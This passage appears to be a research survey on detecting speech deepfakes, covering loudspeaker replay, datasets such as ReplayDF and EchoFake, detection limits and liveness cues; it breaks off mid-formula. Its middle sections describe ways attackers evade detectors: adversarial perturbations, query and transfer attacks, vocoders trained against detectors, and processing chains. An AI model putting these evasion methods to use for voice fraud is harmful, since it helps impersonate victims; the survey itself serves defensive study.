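A loudspeaker changes the sound of a voice considerably. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), the paper on the 2019 challenge's data, assumes that microphones pass all frequencies about equally and leaves their effect out of its simulated replays. Loudspeakers rarely reproduce all frequencies about equally. The tablet in the paper's example put 99% of its power between about 500 and 18,000 hertz, and the paper's lowest quality class covers loudspeakers that produce little below 600 hertz. The fundamental frequency of almost any adult voice is below both of these lower limits.

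Loudspeakers also distort. Convolution can strengthen, weaken or delay the frequencies in a sound, but it can't add new ones. A loudspeaker at high volume does add them, because its coil stops moving in proportion to the current, so a 300-hertz tone may come out with faint companions at 600 and 900. The 2019 simulation handles this by raising the signal to successive powers and giving each power its own response:

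*y* = Σᵢ (*x*ⁱ ∗ *h*ᵢ), for *i* = 1 to 5.

A single impulse response covers only the first of these five terms.

### How this hides a fake

Many generators leave traces at high frequencies. In *SONAR*, Hidekel, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between energy at 7,000 to 8,000 hertz and energy below 4,000 hertz. It was about 0.6 in real speech and near zero or negative in fakes. A loudspeaker that weakens the upper band by a constant factor doesn't change that correlation. But if room noise drowns out the weakened band, the detector loses this evidence and has to rely on whatever else remains in the clip.

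The room's echoes spread each sound out over time. A room's reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fall by 60 decibels, to a millionth of its power. The self-supervised models in current detectors represent speech in steps of about 20 milliseconds. In a room with a reverberation time of half a second, each step also contains the fading sound of the previous 25, which smooths abrupt joins between speech sounds.

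Noise and echo also fill the pauses in speech, which some detectors depend on heavily. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) traced which moments in a clip pushed three detectors towards a verdict of fake. AASIST often reacted to unusually clean silence, and SLS reacted to words that ended without natural reverberation. To check this, the researchers blended the detectors' internal features for each pause with the average features of pauses in genuine speech. At its original threshold, AASIST then accepted 99.99% of fakes, up from 4%. SLS went from 4% to 47%. The third detector, which concentrates on individual speech sounds, barely changed.

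AASIST's equal error rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1% in the same test. The change had shifted the scores of genuine and fake clips in the same direction, so a new threshold would have restored most of the lost accuracy. The test altered features inside the network and didn't involve a real room, so it shows how replay could fool a detector but not how often it does.

Loudspeaker playback also removes bass, adds distortion and, if the source was a recording, adds a second room's echoes. A detector can learn to treat these effects as signs of replay. A detector trained only on clean files has no examples to learn them from, and if its genuine training clips were recorded in ordinary rooms, it may even treat an echo as a sign of a real person.

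### The same fakes before and after playback

Replay makes the largest difference to public detectors in ReplayDF, a collection that Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) describe in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*. They paired loudspeakers and microphones in 109 setups and played the same 480 clips in each, half of them genuine and half fake, in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish. Four text-to-speech systems (Bark, VITS and two versions of XTTS) generated the fakes. The collection has 52,320 recordings, or 132.5 hours of audio. Because the researchers kept the original files, they could compare a detector's results on the same speech before and after playback. They didn't test the stronger attack of tuning the audio to fool a detector.

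All six public detectors did worse on the replayed versions. The best was wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, whose EER rose from 10.6% to 24.8%. Müller and colleagues then trained five new versions of that detector, each on a different dataset. The best of these had an EER of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the replayed ones. The EER of the version trained on ASVspoof 5 rose from 12.5% to 34.8%.

The table gives the share of clips that the best version classified correctly. The last column shows results for the same design after retraining with room responses.

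| Clips | Original files | Replayed | Replayed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes from Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| Fakes from VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| Fakes from XTTS v1.1 | 100.0% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| Fakes from XTTS v2 | 100.0% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| Genuine speech | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

The detector remained as accurate on genuine speech, so its overall accuracy fell only because it mistook more fakes for real speech. Before retraining, it missed about 45% of the replayed fakes. This was far above its equal error rate of 18.2% because its decision threshold didn't suit replayed audio.

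Some of the other versions made the opposite error. Müller and colleagues found that versions that had learned to treat poor sound as a sign of a fake tended to call every replayed clip fake, including the genuine ones. The same loudspeaker can therefore cause a detector to accept a forged voice or reject a real one, depending on the detector.

To test whether noise alone explained the result, the researchers added artificial noise to the original files, at levels from 15 to 40 decibels below the speech. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points on Bark and rose by 3.1 on VITS. It barely changed on either version of XTTS or on genuine speech. Noise at these levels clearly doesn't explain the result on its own, which suggests that the convolution terms matter, although the noise in a very noisy room might have a larger effect.

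Recording quality accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the differences in detection accuracy between setups, based on correlations of 0.42 with listeners' ratings of the sound and 0.51 with a software measure of quality. Fakes tended to be harder to detect with worse equipment. The designers of the 2019 challenge expected cheap loudspeakers to be the easiest to catch, but they were thinking of detectors that look for replay. A tinny loudspeaker can make a replay easy to detect while removing the evidence that the voice was synthetic.

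### Retraining with room responses

A network can learn to detect fakes despite echo and missing frequencies if its training clips are convolved with measured impulse responses. Müller and colleagues did this with responses from their own setups, and the EER fell from 18.2% to 11.1% on replayed speech and from 4.7% to 2.2% on the original files.

This test favored the detector, because the impulse responses came from the same 109 setups as the test recordings, and a defender won't normally have measured the attacker's loudspeaker. The retrained detector still missed about a third of the replayed fakes. One likely reason is that an impulse response doesn't capture the loudspeaker's distortion.

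The number of rooms represented in the training data also matters. In *Room Impulse Responses help attackers to evade Deep Fake Detection*, Luong, Truong and colleagues (2024) used software to add reverberation to the fakes in part of ASVspoof 2021, which raised the EER of wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST from 2.3% to 4.0%. Retraining the detector with 234 recorded room impulse responses raised the EER further, to 8.3%, apparently because the network learned those particular rooms. Retraining it with 117,000 variants of the same recordings, with different reverberation times and echo strengths, brought the EER down to 2.5%. A second detector did slightly better with the small set than with the large one, so more variety doesn't always help.

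Detectors trained on simulated recordings can do much worse on real ones. Neri and Virtanen used only simulated rooms to train detectors that separate live from replayed speech. One detector, for a six-microphone device, had an equal error rate (EER) of 8.3% on new simulated recordings. On real recordings, its EER ranged from 23.6% in one indoor setting to 61.5% in another, which is worse than guessing.

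Delgado and colleagues at Microsoft sent cloned voices into phone calls to a staged call centre, some by real playback through loudspeakers and some by injection, and added the results to their training data. For the test, 80 volunteers role-played customers and fraudsters, using text-to-speech tools of their choice. The researchers report that the realistic training data improved detection on these calls by 57%. A network of 3.6 million parameters trained on all the data did better than networks almost ninety times larger trained only on the usual datasets.

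Fakes played through a loudspeaker remained harder to detect than injected ones. With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine calls, the preferred system caught 76.3% of the loudspeaker fakes and 88.2% of the injected ones. At that threshold, in a call centre where 1 call in 1,000 is a fake played through a loudspeaker and the rest are genuine, about one in fourteen flagged calls would be fake.

### Is a replayed human voice a fake?

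ReplayDF labels a human voice as genuine even after it has been played through a loudspeaker. This would be unsafe for a voice login, because a thief could get in by playing a recording of the owner saying "unlock the front door". It makes sense for a newsroom, where a reporter might record a minister's speech from the loudspeakers at the back of a hall. The recording is a replay, but the minister did say those words. King draws a related distinction between countermeasures, which protect an automated speaker check, and deepfake detectors, which warn a human listener.

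A single real-or-fake label can't serve both users. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2024), in *A New Approach to Voice Authenticity*, had already called such labels oversimplified. Their example was a clip of the American politician Nancy Pelosi's real voice, which someone had slowed down to make her sound drunk.

Using four classes keeps the origin of the voice separate from whether a loudspeaker played it. The table shows how the two users should treat each class.

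| Class | Voice login | Newsroom checking a quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Human, not replayed | Accept | Genuine |
| Human, replayed | Reject | Genuine |
| Synthetic, not replayed | Reject | Fake |
| Synthetic, replayed | Reject | Fake |

A detector with four outputs gives a probability for each class: human speech, *p*(H); replayed human speech, *p*(HR); synthetic speech, *p*(S); and replayed synthetic speech, *p*(SR). Each user adds up the probabilities that matter to them, so the login should raise an alarm when *p*(HR) + *p*(S) + *p*(SR) is high, and the newsroom when *p*(S) + *p*(SR) is high. If a clip gets 0.05, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.20, in that order, the login's total is 0.95, so it refuses entry. The newsroom's total is 0.25, so its editor would probably treat the quotation as real.

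Splitting the label can show which question a detector gets wrong, which a single label would hide, but it doesn't make the underlying questions any easier. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) tried a similar split with speech that software had altered, for instance by making a voice breathy or creaky, instead of replayed speech. On 8,000 test clips, their four-class detector was wrong only twice about whether software had altered the speech, but 1,056 times about whether the speaker was human. In 683 of those 1,056 errors, it labelled an altered human voice as synthetic.

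### Training on all four classes

Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) built the EchoFake dataset around these four classes. It contains 81,890 clips from 13,005 speakers, totaling 126.4 hours. They took genuine speech from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, and cloned voices with 11 text-to-speech systems. They physically replayed about half of the fakes and a large share of the genuine clips.

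EchoFake has two test sets. The closed set uses the same generators and replay conditions as the training data, with a laptop or tablet playing to one of two phones, in one of two rooms, at 15 or 50 centimetres. The open set has new speakers, five new generators, and a new room with new loudspeakers and microphones. For a yes-or-no verdict, Zhang and colleagues count replayed human speech as spoofed, as a voice login would. An EER from EchoFake therefore isn't comparable with one from ReplayDF, where a detector should accept replayed human speech.

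A wav2vec 2.0 detector trained on EchoFake had an equal error rate of 0.27% on the closed set and 11.86% on the open set. With replay in the training data, playing a fake through a loudspeaker no longer did much to hide it. On the open set, the detector caught 99.7% of the fakes that hadn't been replayed and 97.1% of those that had. But it caught only 67.6% of the replayed human speech, so more than nine-tenths of the spoofed clips it missed were real voices played through a loudspeaker.

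When Zhang and colleagues removed the replayed clips from the training data and kept the amount of data equal, the detector's average EER on five conventional test sets rose by about four points, so including the clips had done no great harm there. The same design trained only on the older 2019 ASVspoof clips did much worse on EchoFake, with an EER of 42.9% on the open set.

ReplayFactor, the strongest system so far on EchoFake's open set, builds the two questions into the network. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayFactor*, start from a self-supervised speech model and split its output into two branches, one for human against synthetic and one for live against replayed. The replay branch also receives constant-Q cepstral coefficients, the older hand-designed features. A learned gate *g*, between 0 and 1, sets how much they count for each clip:

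*e*(replay) = *e*(speech model) + *g* · *e*(coefficients).

A final classifier combines the branches and picks one of the four classes. During training, an extra penalty pushes each branch to produce similar descriptions of clips that share an answer to its question, such as live and replayed human voices in the source branch.

ReplayFactor cut the open-set EER from 11.86% to 3.05%. Part of that gain comes from a newer speech model, since the same model with an ordinary four-class output reached 7.26%. The old coefficients mattered most among the additions, and without them the EER was 8.11%. He and colleagues also report F1, a score for each class that combines precision *P*, the share of clips with a given label that deserve it, and recall *R*, the share of the class that the detector finds:

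F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Averaged over the four classes, F1 rose from 61.0% to 76.4%.

The system transferred poorly to ReplayDF, which covers other languages and many more devices, with an F1 of 38.3% for replayed human speech and 40.3% for replayed fakes. It still did better than the five other detectors in the comparison, none of which exceeded 8% for replayed human speech or 26% for replayed fakes. A low F1 doesn't always mean a missed attack, because a login system would reject a clip under either replay label, but the newsroom needs to know whether the replayed voice is human or fake.

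He and colleagues also built ReplayFake-CN, which consists entirely of replayed fake Chinese speech. It contains 184,954 clips (232.5 hours) from 22 text-to-speech systems. They played these through nine loudspeakers and recorded them on eight phones and two pairs of smart glasses, giving 90 combinations of loudspeaker and recorder. After training on nearly 400,000 clips, ReplayFactor correctly labelled 97.0% of the test clips when only the speech generator was new to it, 83.0% when only the devices were new, and 73.8% when both were. An ordinary design trained on the same data scored within half a percentage point of ReplayFactor on the last two tests.

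The detector lost far more accuracy on new devices than on new voices. The loudspeakers in the collection differ noticeably in how much they weaken sound above 4,000 hertz, and the smart glasses distorted the spectrum more than the phones did. ReplayFake-CN has no genuine speech, so its accuracy figures don't measure how many genuine speakers the detector would reject.

Detecting a fake voice played through a loudspeaker is easier for a smart lock with its own microphone than for the newsroom. The lock only has to distinguish a loudspeaker from a person speaking, whether or not the replayed voice was human. The newsroom has to find any signs of synthesis that remain after the loudspeaker and the room have altered the sound, and the detectors of late 2026 still do this poorly on unfamiliar equipment.

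## What can an attacker do who studies the detector?

The tests so far used generators, codecs and loudspeakers that nobody had tuned to get past a particular detector. A fraudster who expects a large payment may do that tuning. An adaptive attacker, who knows something about the detector or can try clips on it, looks for whatever it handles worst, so its average error rate is a poor guide to the risk. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, argue that collecting more data can't close every gap because there are too many combinations of conditions to cover. Ten generators, ten codecs, ten rooms and ten kinds of noise already make 10,000 combinations, and the attacker needs only one that the detector's developers missed.

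### What the attacker wants and knows

The attacker wants a fake that the detector scores as genuine. The fake must also contain the right words in the victim's voice, and it must sound natural enough not to alarm a listener. As an optimisation, the attacker tries to

maximise *s*(*x*) over all clips *x* in *A*,

where *s* is the detector's score, which is higher for speech that seems more genuine, and *A* is the set of fakes that meet the other conditions. The attack works once *s*(*x*) reaches the operator's threshold.

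A clip that passes the detector but no longer sounds like the victim is useless for fraud. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2021) describes the checks a clip must pass at a bank. It has to get past a spoofing detector, a speaker verifier and software that checks the words, and it has to convince a person who may listen to it if the victim later disputes the transaction.

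How close an attacker can get depends on their access to the detector. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), which concerns fake singing, defines the usual levels:

- **Full knowledge**, or white-box access: the attacker has the detector's parameters and can calculate how any small change to the sound would move the score.
- **Queries only**: the attacker can submit clips and see the score or verdict, but has to work by trial and error.
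- **Transfer**: the attacker never touches the real detector. They beat a substitute that they have built or downloaded and hope that the same clip beats the real one.

Anyone can download an open research detector and examine it fully. Someone who buys a smart lock can query its detector at home for as long as they like. A bank's private detector is harder to reach because each query may require another phone call, so an attacker is more likely to develop an attack on a different detector and then try it on the bank's. This has a fair chance of working because many detectors learn from the same public datasets and pick up similar shortcuts.

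### Earlier attacks: adding a faint sound

Most earlier attacks took a finished fake and added an adversarial perturbation, a faint sound calculated to raise the detector's score. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector can shift each of the 64,000 samples in a four-second clip in the direction that raises the score. Random noise shifts some samples the right way and others the wrong way, so its effects mostly cancel. If every sample mattered equally and the effects added up, the calculated shifts would move the score about 250 times as far as random ones of the same size.

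*Watching the Wrong Thing* (Gavin_Lee, 2026), a project report on two detectors, compared calculated perturbations with random noise of the same energy. The perturbations flipped AASIST's verdict on 91.9% of the clips attacked, and the noise flipped it on 0.09%. A detector can therefore do well in tests with added noise and still have almost no resistance to an attacker who has its parameters.

Kassis and Hengartner had already shown in 2021 that an attacker doesn't need the target's parameters. They trained substitute models, made clips that fooled them, and sent those clips to systems that combined a speaker verifier with one of the top spoofing detectors from the 2019 ASVspoof challenge. Their best success rate was 93.57%. They also attacked such systems over a phone network, which distorts the perturbation along with the speech.

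Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?*, compared attackers with different levels of access to the detector. They trained four detectors on the 2019 ASVspoof clips and attacked them with 100 fakes from each of three collections, the 2019 test set and two unfamiliar ones. Attackers with full knowledge of the detector got nearly every unfamiliar fake through, and between 60% and 100% of the 2019 fakes, depending on how the attack was tuned. Attackers who could only query the detector still got more than 90% of the unfamiliar fakes through. On the 2019 fakes, they beat RawNet2 almost every time and the other three detectors about 60% of the time. Attacks built on one detector and then used against another were less predictable, and worked best against detectors that already handled that kind of speech badly.

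Adding a perturbation is an extra processing step that can leave its own traces. Research published in 2026 describes ways to avoid this step.

### Searching a generator's ordinary output

A text-to-speech system's output varies with the text, and some of it is harder to detect. *FoeGlass* (Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for these hard cases. The researchers are at Michigan State University and Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection. A language model writes a text, a speech generator reads it aloud, and the detector scores the audio, which isn't altered after generation. The language model then receives the score and writes another text. It also receives a warning if the new clip sounds too much like earlier ones, which stops it from repeating one success.

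The main experiments used three generators and eight detectors, with 500 clips for each pairing and five repetitions. For comparison, the same language model wrote texts without seeing any scores. The table shows the share of fakes that the detectors missed in some of these pairings and two from a supplementary test. AST and the constant-Q detectors are networks that treat a chart of the sound as a picture. DF Arena 1B is a newer detector with about a billion parameters.

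| Generator | Detector | Missed without search | Missed with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS v2 | Constant-Q, trained on VoxCelebSpoof | 2.2% | 96.3% |
| VITS | Constant-Q, trained on ASVspoof 5 | 16.9% | 81.3% |
| VITS | AASIST | 4.5% | 31.6% |
| Kokoro | DF Arena 1B | 0.6% | 27.2% |
| XTTS v2 | AST, trained on ASVspoof 5 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Kokoro | AST, trained on ASVspoof 5 | 95.6% | 100.0% |

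The search made no difference to AST on XTTS v2, but an attacker could beat the same detector without a search by switching to Kokoro. DF Arena 1B held up better than most, but it still went from missing one fake in 170 before the search to missing more than one in four after it.

The constant-Q detector's results on VITS cast the most doubt on public benchmarks. Its training data included VITS clips from ASVspoof 5, and it missed only 0.35% of those. But it missed 17% of VITS clips with new, ordinary text and 81% of the clips the search found. Training a detector on a generator's output therefore doesn't ensure that it will catch everything the generator can produce. This is probably because the text affects rhythm, pauses and stress, and the detector had learned incidental features of the speech in its training set.

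Clips found by attacking one detector usually got past other detectors more often than ordinary clips did, so an attacker could search against a public detector and use the results elsewhere. FoeGlass could choose any text, but a fraudster who wants a payment released has to ask for it. They can rephrase the request, but they have far fewer texts to try. Dehdashtian and colleagues also didn't test commercial detectors.

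### Training the generator against the detector

Many text-to-speech systems end with a vocoder, the component that turns a description of the sound into a waveform. In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) trained a standard vocoder further. Its normal objective rewards output that sounds like the original recordings, and they added a penalty that grows when a fixed detector recognises the output as synthetic. After training, the system runs as fast as before, and the attack is built into all the speech it produces.

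They trained one version against RawNet2 and another against both RawNet2 and a detector called TSSD. They did not use AASIST in training, so the results on it measure how well the attack transfers to a new detector.

| Equal error rate | RawNet2 | TSSD | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vocoder | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Trained against RawNet2 | 39.1% | 38.3% | 21.1% |
| Trained against RawNet2 and TSSD | 43.9% | 43.3% | 23.3% |

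Twenty expert listeners judged the versions trained to fool a detector more realistic than the original, and the version trained against both detectors came closest to real speech. The distance between the synthetic and real recordings, as measured by software, also fell from 31.3 to 17.8. Cui and colleagues suggest that some of the traces detectors rely on are flaws that people can also hear, so removing them makes the speech more convincing to listeners as well as harder for detectors to catch.

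The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the detector penalty from the effect of more training, because no vocoder got the extra training without the penalty. All three detectors were trained on fakes made with the original vocoder, so any change to the vocoder might have made its output harder for them to detect. Two other results support this possibility. Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, fine-tuned a different part of a speech generator without a spoofing detector in the objective, and the error rates of fixed detectors still rose. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), which describes an attack on speaker verification, reports that a spoofing detector was much worse at recognising the attack's output than speech from a standard generator, and gives changes in the vocoder as a likely cause.

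The distinction may not matter much to a defender. The result suggests that ordinary product development can make synthetic speech harder to detect, even when no one is trying to evade a detector. Cui and colleagues tested only one text-to-speech system, on clean files, so it is still unclear how much of the effect would remain over a phone line.

### Chains of everyday processing

An attacker who can't retrain a generator can still process its output. *DeePen* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) found that simple signal processing could fool every commercial and academic detector tested, but a person had to choose each attack by hand. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) automated this work at Resemble AI, which sells both synthetic voices and a detector, and targeted the company's own production detector.

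Proteus can apply 35 kinds of everyday processing, including compression, echo, background noise and simulated internet calls, at different strengths, which gives about 110 variants. The program tries each variant on a clip, keeps those that move the detector's score furthest, and then adds another step to each. Before each processed clip reaches the detector, software checks that a transcriber can still recover the words and that the voice still resembles the speaker's.

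The run covered eight clips, four genuine and four fake. Of 17,405 candidate processing chains, 4,847 remained after excluding those that damaged the speech too much. The 100 chains with the largest effect all made genuine speech look fake. The strongest used only artificial reverberation and a common internet codec, and moved a genuine recording's score by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The order of processing also mattered. In one chain, automatic volume control moved the score by 0.13, but MP3 compression applied immediately afterwards moved it by another 0.51. A developer who tests each kind of processing separately would miss this effect.

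Four genuine clips are a very small sample, and one fragile recording could account for many of the 100 chains. Ranking chains by how far they move the score also doesn't show how many fakes crossed the threshold after a smaller change. Still, the direction of the result fits the false alarms on compressed and cleaned-up speech described earlier. Gavin_Lee found something similar when the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors. On speech from an unfamiliar collection, perturbations made both detectors reject nearly all the genuine clips attacked.

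In the company's online summary, also titled *Proteus* (2026), the researchers call this the right way for a security detector to fail, since they found no reliable way to make a fake pass. That is reasonable for a call centre, where staff can ring a customer back, but less reassuring in politics or in court. A politician recorded saying something damaging could circulate a processed copy that detectors classify as synthetic. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake.

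### The limit on any detector

Better detectors might, in principle, fix all of these weaknesses. Whether they can depends on how much real and fake speech still differ, and total variation (TV) measures this. If *H* is the distribution of human speech that reaches the detector and *M* the distribution of fakes, then

TV(*H*, *M*) = max over *E* of |P(*E* | *H*) − P(*E* | *M*)|,

where *E* is any set of clips that anyone could define. Suppose 60% of fakes and 40% of genuine clips contain a certain faint buzz, and no other property or combination of properties separates them better. The TV is then 0.2. It would be 0 if the two kinds of speech were identical in distribution and 1 if they never overlapped.

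Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, were the first to apply the following limit to AI-generated content. They had text in mind, but the result holds for any two distributions:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The limit follows from the definition of TV, which implies that at any threshold, the share of fakes a detector catches minus the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags is at most TV. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second, and the right-hand side of the formula is the area under the highest curve that this rule allows.

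With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2 between genuine and fake speech, the upper limit on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Given one genuine clip and one fake, even the best possible detector would rate the genuine one as more suspicious about a third of the time. If it flagged 1% of genuine clips, it could catch at most 21% of fakes. Its equal error rate would be at least (1 − TV)/2, or 40%.

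Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as generators improve, and they estimated that it did so for text as the GPT-2 language models got larger. TV still seems to be large for speech. A detector with an equal error rate of *e* implies a TV of at least 1 − 2*e*, so Teffic-Audio's 1.45% on the public leaderboard implies at least 0.97 for those test clips. RawNet2 did little better than guessing on fakes from the vocoder trained against two detectors, but AASIST's equal error rate of 23.3% on the same clips implies a TV of at least 0.53. RawNet2 therefore missed substantial evidence that was still in the audio.

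The limit also applies only to a single sample. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a defender can often collect more. If the TV is above zero, the TV between sets of *n* independent samples approaches 1 as *n* grows. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/TV². *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, calls the original conclusion pessimistic because it doesn't account for multiple samples.

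With the faint buzz, a detector that judges one clip is wrong 40% of the time. A majority vote over 25 independent clips is wrong about 15% of the time, and one over 101 clips about 2%. A ten-minute call contains 150 four-second clips, so a detector that analyses only the first four seconds loses much of the accuracy that voting could add. But the clips in one call aren't independent. They share a speaker, a microphone and a generator, and if a customer's phone adds a buzz, it will add it to all 150. Longer calls should therefore help less than the formula implies, and a scammer can keep the call short.

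### Why a shared channel cannot help

Chakraborty and colleagues' argument uses a result called the data-processing inequality, which also has a consequence for phone lines and loudspeakers. If real and fake speech pass through the same channel *K*, then

TV(*K*(*H*), *K*(*M*)) ≤ TV(*H*, *M*).

No detector can do better on phone-quality copies than the best possible detector does on the original files, because someone with the originals could send them through the same phone line, run the phone-quality detector on the output, and get the same result. Compression, noise and echo can destroy evidence of synthesis, but they can't create any.

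The rule applies only to the best possible detector. A real detector can improve when a channel removes something that was misleading it. In the ReplayDF study, for example, added noise slightly improved accuracy on VITS fakes. The rule also requires real and fake speech to pass through the same channel, so it doesn't apply to a smart lock, where only the fake speech passes through a loudspeaker.

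This rule doesn't apply to a second sensor either, because the sensor takes a new measurement instead of processing the recording. It can add evidence that the recording doesn't contain, unless the attacker can forge that measurement too.

### Retraining on the attacks

Developers can respond to an attack by training the detector on it. Dehdashtian and colleagues report gains of up to 41% from this. They fine-tuned a detector called RawNetLite on the clips that FoeGlass had found, and a figure labelled "accuracy" fell from 49.6 to 8.2. The figure makes sense only as the percentage of fakes missed, and elsewhere in the paper RawNetLite also missed 49.6% of ordinary VITS clips. Fine-tuning on ordinary VITS clips lowered the figure to 29.6, so about half of the improvement came from seeing more VITS speech of any kind.

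The test clips were also ordinary VITS output. The result shows that hard examples make better training material than random ones, but not that the retrained detector would withstand a new search. The test couldn't measure any increase in false alarms because it contained no genuine speech.

Retraining generalized better for Shin and colleagues. They retrained a detector on speech from their altered generator and tested it on different speakers. Its equal error rate fell from 19.4% to 7.5%, and it also got better at detecting speech from the unaltered generator, which it hadn't trained on. The alteration had removed the evidence that the old detector used but left other evidence that the retrained one could learn. An attacker could then alter the generator again.

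*Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) tested a detector against an attack that adapts to it by passing fake speech through a filter chosen to cause the most detection errors. The filter is a short impulse response, like that of a small room. Adversarial training, which uses such filters throughout the detector's training, cut its equal error rate under attack from 14.0% to 6.9% when the speech resembled the training data. In a harder test, it cut the rate from 37.2% to 27.8%, so the attack was still often effective. Training with random filters left the rate at 36.7% in the harder test, so the gain came from training on the worst cases rather than from variety.

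In the same experiments, training against added noise worked nearly as well on familiar speech as training against filters, but it didn't protect against filters on real-world recordings. A developer therefore has to guess which kind of attack is coming. Engineers at Resemble AI add the chains that Proteus finds to the training data and then run the search again. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses before customers do, but the paper gives no error rates for the retrained detector.

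### Combining detectors and hiding scores

A defender could run several detectors, so that a fake has to pass all of them. *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system in which a language model chooses and combines detection tools. The system had the best average results in a comparison covering codecs, echo, background music and other everyday distortions. Those distortions weren't tailored to fool the system, so the result mainly supports using it on poor recordings.

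Cui and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test, and its result favours the attacker. Training one vocoder against two detectors beat both and also did slightly more damage to a third. Combining detectors helps most when they fail on different clips, but the transfer results suggest that many fail on the same ones. Combining them can also increase false alarms, by up to three times if three detectors each flag 1% of genuine calls and any one can raise the alarm for staff to deal with.

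Hiding the detector's scores removes the feedback that guides query attacks. FoeGlass, Proteus and Liu and colleagues' query attack all use the score from each attempt. An attacker who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" can't tell whether a failed clip came close. Liu and colleagues recommend restricting access to detectors, limiting the rate of queries and keeping the training data secret. A query limit would have to be strict to stop a search like FoeGlass, which used only 500 clips per run, and a patient attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts. None of these measures stops transfer attacks. Hiding scores also makes the detector less useful to honest users, such as a newsroom editor who needs to know whether a quotation scored 0.51 or 0.99.

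### Does a beatable detector still raise the cost?

Gavin_Lee argues that a defence can be worth keeping even if an attacker can evade it. The project added a monitor that looks for signs of tampering in AASIST's internal activity. When perturbations targeted both AASIST and the monitor, the monitor detected tampering worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.09. But the share of attacks that fooled AASIST fell from 92.2% to 13.0%, because perturbations that evade the monitor are less effective at changing AASIST's score.

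However, the attacker doesn't have to hide from the monitor. At a setting that flags 5% of harmlessly processed clips, the monitor catches about 61% of ordinary attacks. An attacker who ignores it would get roughly 36% of clips past both defences, compared with 13% when hiding from it. That is still far below 92%, but a 5% false alarm rate would overwhelm the call centre in the earlier example. A better attack that hides from the monitor might also get more than 13% through, and the trick wasn't available on the second detector, where the monitor's best position was also the point that controlled the verdict.

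The cost of evading a detector deters attackers most when they have to pay it again for each clip. Detector-guided vocoders weaken this deterrent because they are trained once, and anyone with a copy can then use them for free. A family scam that brings in a few thousand dollars could easily justify downloading such a tool, even if it might not justify building one.

An attacker's chance of success also depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a detector catches 80% of an attacker's clips. If the bank freezes the account at the first alarm, the attacker has a one in five chance. If the bank does nothing and the attacker can try ten times with unrelated clips, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

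## Can a microphone tell a mouth from a loudspeaker?

A fraudster can retrain a speech generator until a detector no longer recognises its output as synthetic. But to open a voice-controlled lock, they still have to play that output through a loudspeaker near the lock. A mouth and a loudspeaker move air differently, and an ordinary microphone can pick up some of the difference.

### Breath on the microphone

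When people say "p" or "b", they block the airflow and then release it in a burst, which you can feel with a hand in front of your lips. When the burst hits a microphone, it makes a low thump called pop noise. A loudspeaker moves air back and forth without blowing out a stream of it, so it reproduces the thump badly. Shiota, Villavicencio and colleagues (2015), in *Voice liveness detection algorithms based on pop noise caused by human breath*, proposed treating pop noise as a sign that a live person is speaking.

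The cue works only at close range. A breath slows and spreads out quickly, so a smart speaker across the kitchen picks up the words but not the puff. A foam cover over the microphone has much the same effect. *POCO* (Akimoto, Liew and colleagues, 2020) provides recordings made at various distances and positions, partly so that researchers could study this. The cue also depends on the words spoken, since "hello" contains no burst. In *Voice liveness detection using phoneme-based pop-noise detector for speaker verification*, Mochizuki, Shiota and Kiya (2018) found that earlier detectors depended on the phrase and the type of microphone. They got better results by focusing on the speech sounds that should produce a pop.

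A detector that treats pops as proof that a live person is speaking may also accept artificial pops. Jamdar and Belman (2026), in *Pop Goes the Verifier*, tested this by adding synthetic speech with artificial pops, labelled as genuine, to a pop detector's training data. The detector's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.7%, but this is weak evidence because the detector hardly worked to begin with. Even with its full training data, it was right only 69% of the time on a test set where calling every clip fake would have been right 90% of the time. Adding the same synthetic speech without the pops lowered accuracy slightly more, so the pops probably didn't cause the drop.

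### What the loudspeaker's box adds

Although a loudspeaker weakens the bass of a voice, its enclosure also resonates, adding a faint hum at roughly 20 to 60 hertz, lower than a human voice can go. A detector can compare the energy *E* in two bands,

*B* = *E*(20–80 Hz) / *E*(20–250 Hz),

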